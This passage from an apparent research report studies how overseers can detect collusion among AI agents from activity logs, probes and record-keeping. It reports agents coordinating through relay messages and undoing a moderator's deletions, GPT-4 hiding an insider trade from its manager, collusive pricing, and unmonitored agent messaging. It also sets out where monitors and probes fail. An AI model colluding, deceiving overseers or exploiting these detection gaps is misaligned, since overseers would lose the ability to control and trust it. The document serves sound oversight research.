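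The text of the posts was far more informative. Murtuza found relay messages in 4,320 revisions, or 31.6% of the total, by searching for words the agents used, such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer". An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33. A check of 132 matches suggested that few were accidental, but it could not show how many messages the new search missed.

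Murtuza left eight hub pages out of the corrected test. One was probably the front page, which had 2,327 revisions by 342 agents. Adding the eight pages back increases the number of pairs twentyfold, to 556,513, because the number of possible pairs on a page grows with the square of its revisions. The agents and the moderator fought hardest on the front page, so Murtuza kept it in the analyses that did not depend on counting pairs.

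The moderator's deletions resemble the experiment of closing a suspected channel. On average, a page had 0.6 fewer revisions in the week after a deletion than in the week before. However, the moderator deleted pages because agents had recently written on them, so some decline was likely anyway. The archive also links 62 revisions by 53 agents to the deletions they reversed. Many agents therefore persisted, but each could have decided to restore a page without consulting the others.

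### Running the eigenvalue test on the wiki

Suppose an overseer counts the daily revisions by each of the 606 active agents for 42 days. The ratio q is 606/42, or 14.4, and the upper edge of the bulk is (1 + √14.4)², or about 23. At most 41 eigenvalues can be above zero, and they average 14.8. The strong ring from the running example, with 20 members and a correlation of 0.3, would be expected to produce an outlier near 23.7, barely above the 5% critical value of 23.4. Even if the overseer detected the ring, the squared overlap between the measured and true eigenvectors would be only 0.16, too low to identify the members.

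The small number of revisions per agent is a further problem. Suppose each agent acts at random times, with an average of λ actions per bin. The members of a ring all work at double their usual rate in a random half of the bins and stop completely in the other half. Each member's count then has a variance of λ from its own random timing and λ² from the changes in rate. Only the second part is common to the ring, so the correlation between two members is

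λ² / (λ + λ²) = λ / (1 + λ).

Infrequent actions therefore produce weak correlations even when a group coordinates strongly. With daily bins, a group of 20 needs a correlation of 0.20 to reach the detection threshold. This requires a λ of 0.25, or 10.5 revisions per agent over the 42 days. The active agents on the wiki averaged 10.7, so even a group that switched completely on and off together would only just reach the threshold.

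Real editing sessions make outliers more likely to arise by chance. If every agent were active on only one day, chosen at random, agents active on the same day would have identical series, and a day with 23 of them would produce an eigenvalue above the edge. An average day would have 14, but in about six logs out of ten, at least one day would reach 23 by chance.

Hourly bins lower the edge to 3.2, but at least 98.9% of entries would be zero. Narrower bins contain fewer actions, which weakens the correlation, so the ring would need 43 revisions per agent.

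The launch schedule could also produce an outlier, as with the agents that joined halfway through a log. The references to "cohorts" suggest that the wiki's agents started in batches.

The wiki's log also omits page views, though it records saves, deletions, reverts and probes. An agent that read an answer and used it in its task left no trace unless it also edited a page. Axios also reported other sites, so even a complete log of this wiki would probably cover only some of the agents' contacts.

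### Moltbook

*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) analyses an archive of Moltbook, a site similar to Reddit where only AI agents can post, comment and vote. The archive covers 90,704 agents and 2.73 million interactions between January 28 and February 20, 2026, which is only about 30 interactions per agent over 24 days.

With 576 hourly bins, q is 157 and the edge is about 184. A correlation of 0.00014 between every pair of agents would reach the detection threshold, so the working day alone would almost certainly produce an outlier. But a group of 20 agents would need a correlation of 0.66 to reach the same threshold.

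An overseer could improve the test by dropping inactive agents. Yee and Koh place 93.5% of the agents in a low-activity periphery, which leaves 5,882 outside it. About 1,400 of these are better connected than the ordinary active contributors. The table compares these groups with the wiki and the running example. Its last column gives the average number of actions per agent needed for an on-and-off ring of 20 to reach the threshold.

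| Log | Agents | Bins | Upper edge | Correlation needed in a group of 20 | Actions needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 200 | 800 | 2.25 | 0.03 | 22 |
| Wiki, daily bins | 606 | 42 | 23 | 0.20 | 10.5 |
| Wiki, hourly bins | 606 | 1,008 | 3.2 | 0.04 | 43 |
| Moltbook, all agents | 90,704 | 576 | 184 | 0.66 | 1,120 |
| Moltbook, outside the periphery | 5,882 | 576 | 17.6 | 0.17 | 116 |
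| Moltbook, best-connected agents | 1,400 | 576 | 6.5 | 0.08 | 51 |

These are best cases, since bursts and persistence raise the edge further. The 5,882 agents would still have enough actions if they accounted for at least a quarter of all interactions, which seems likely. The overseer should select agents by their number of actions. Yee and Koh grouped the agents by position in the network of replies and mentions, so a sample based on those groups would favour agents that respond to one another.

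If an outlier appeared, it would be hard to explain from the archive, which doesn't record which model each agent uses. The same gap affects Yee and Koh's evidence that behaviour spreads on Moltbook. They looked for phrases of two to five words that appeared in posts by at least two agents, and treated the earliest post as the source. This gave 10,323 "cascades" and 8.6 million adoptions, or about three adoptions for every interaction in the archive. Agents were more likely to adopt a phrase after more exposures, though with diminishing returns.

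Some of this may be imitation, but two agents running the same model are likely to use the same phrases anyway, especially when discussing the same subject. Sustained cooperation seems to have been rare. Only 164 of 60,045 technical threads met Yee and Koh's criteria for it, which included having at least three agents and five comments and lasting at least half an hour.

### Trading across firms

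Financial regulators have a strong interest in this kind of test, but there is very little evidence from live markets. In their survey of trading agents, Ren and colleagues found no study that recorded coordination across firms in a live market. Nearly all the logs of messages or coordination came from simulated markets or from agents within a single firm's system. No reviewed study had applied the Lakonishok–Shleifer–Vishny herding measure to live trading by agents. This standard measure tests whether traders buy or sell a particular stock together more often than chance would explain.

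A combined log can reveal a ring that doesn't show up in any single firm's log. Suppose the 200 agents in the running example belong to 20 firms with ten agents each, and a ring has one member at every firm. Each firm's own log contains only one member, so it can't show the correlation between members. In the combined 800-bin log, the ring's 20 members, with a correlation of 0.1, produce an outlier near 3.3.

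Ren and colleagues suggest starting with live arenas, where agents trade in public and anyone can check their trades on a blockchain. In one arena, six leading models traded cryptocurrency with real money. A matrix of six agents needs little data, and with 500 time bins its upper edge would be only 1.23. The test could show whether these six models trade alike, but the result would be weak evidence about thousands of agents with different instructions at competing firms.

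### Accounts that act in lockstep

Social networks have a similar problem with fake accounts. One operator may control hundreds of accounts that like the same pages or follow the same people at about the same time. The platform can look for this lockstep behaviour by comparing both what the accounts acted on and when. Comparing targets also helps when logs are sparse, because a few matching targets can be stronger evidence than a few matching hours.

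Suppose each of the 606 active wiki agents had edited ten different pages, chosen at random from the 2,647 pages in the corrected test. Among the 183,315 pairs of agents, an average of about one pair would share three pages by chance, but only about one log in 250 would contain a pair sharing four. An overseer could therefore notice two agents that shared four pages, even though each had made only ten edits.

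This calculation assumes that all pages are equally popular. On the wiki, 342 agents edited the front page, so more than 58,000 pairs of agents have that page in common. A suitable null distribution has to preserve each page's popularity as well as each agent's number of edits. Requiring the edits to fall within the same hour would make accidental matches even rarer.

Machine learning researchers have also compared many identities to find ones that are too similar. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* cites earlier work that used cosine similarity to detect "sybils", fake participants in a system where many devices train a model together. Cosine similarity is correlation computed without first subtracting each series' average.

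Lockstep behaviour is less suspicious among AI agents, however, than among accounts that supposedly belong to separate people. If a hundred such accounts behave identically, the platform has evidence that one person controls them, which may already break its rules. A company that runs a hundred agents is usually open about controlling them all, and may want them to behave identically. Finding a common controller often ends an investigation into fake accounts, but for agents it only provides a label to compare with the eigenvector.

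### Detectors that read the models' internals

An operator that runs the models itself can also use probes, simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activations. The usual measure of their accuracy, AUROC, is the probability that a colluding group scores higher than an honest one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, probes trained on agents instructed to collude reached 1.00 on familiar scenarios, but when the task structure changed, the best method caught only 38% of colluding runs at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, ran the same kind of probe on four models and got only 0.65 to 0.80 after such a change. AUROC was between 0.49 and 0.73 in a test where nobody had told the agents to collude. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes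 Read?*, found that probes mostly detect the instruction to collude rather than the decision to collude. When they removed the instruction from the agents' context, their best probe's AUROC for separating colluders from agents that had refused fell from 1.00 to 0.61. They also showed that scoring agents after a vote can give away the answer, since a rule based only on the votes reached 0.990. Comparisons with monitors of the conversation can mislead too, because in 57% of attempts no colluder argued for its goal in public. Molinari and Bettineschi's own detector, much like the eigenvalue test, needs no labelled examples of collusion. It looks for concepts that two agents share with each other more than with the rest. It scored 0.92 on familiar scenarios but only 0.52 when agents had different roles, probably because honest agents with related roles share concepts too.

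### What a log should contain

Operators could provide much better data than the public archives. Molinari and Bettineschi describe a separate incident in July 2026 in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents exchanged over 70,000 messages on an unmonitored board, or about 58 messages per agent. That is about twice the number of interactions per agent on Moltbook. An operator can also record what its agents read and which tools they used.

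Ren and colleagues list ten kinds of record that a reviewer needs to reconstruct a trading decision. The eigenvalue test needs several of the same records, but for every agent, including those nobody suspects. It also needs a record of when each agent was running.

| Field | Use | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Identity assigned by the operator or platform | Gives each agent a single series | One agent with several names can look like a group |
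| Start and stop times | Distinguish an idle agent from an absent one | A batch of launches looks like coordination |
| Time of every action, on a common clock | Allows any bin width and shows who acted first | Clock errors hide or reverse the order of events |
| Type and target of every action | Allows comparison of pages, stocks or files | Popular targets are hard to separate from coordination |
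| Inputs and when they arrived | Allow regression and shuffling among similar bins | A shared feed looks like a ring |
| Messages and shared memory, both read and written | Show possible channels of influence | Agents that only read leave no trace |
| Model, prompt and settings, with dates of changes | Help explain an eigenvector | An update can look like a ring |
| Human interventions, outages and audits | Provide experiments and explain sudden changes | The overseer may blame the agents for an outside event |

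The agents' own explanations are a poor substitute for these records. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 traded on an insider tip in most runs and usually hid the reason from its manager. In another experiment, the most collusive pricing model openly stated that it intended to cooperate. The model whose stated reasoning was most faithful still charged more than the competitive price. An overseer may want to keep these explanations for investigators, but should not use them to decide which agents acted independently.

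The fields must also match across files. In the wiki archive, one file listed pages with a prefix and another listed them without it, so none of the 5,217 deletions matched a page at first. After Murtuza corrected the names, 3,969 did. In one test file, a standard program for reading dates silently discarded three of 903 valid timestamps. Murtuza also found that removing rarely active agents too early had hidden the events the analysis was meant to detect. An overseer should keep every agent in the original log and exclude rarely active ones only from tests that require it.

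If the overseer plans to run isolated copies of the agents, the log must contain enough to recreate each agent's prompt, memory and inputs. Ren and colleagues report a study in which leading models repeated their decisions on identical inputs only 50% to 96% of the time, so the overseer needs to run each copy several times. Idowu and colleagues recommend replaying episodes under changed conditions and restricting communication in some of the replays. They also suggest choosing some audits at random, so that agents cannot predict when they will be audited and behave well only then.

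Agents should not be able to alter the records. US rules already require broker-dealers to store electronic records in a form that nobody can overwrite, or to keep a trail that lets them recreate any altered record. The EU's AI Act requires operators to keep logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, far longer than the eight days in the running example. But Ren and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't list algorithmic trading as high-risk, and that the US rules cover a firm's books rather than an agent's internal records. They found no supervisory text that prescribes a record format for agents, so a regulator combining logs from 20 firms would first have to get them to agree on one.
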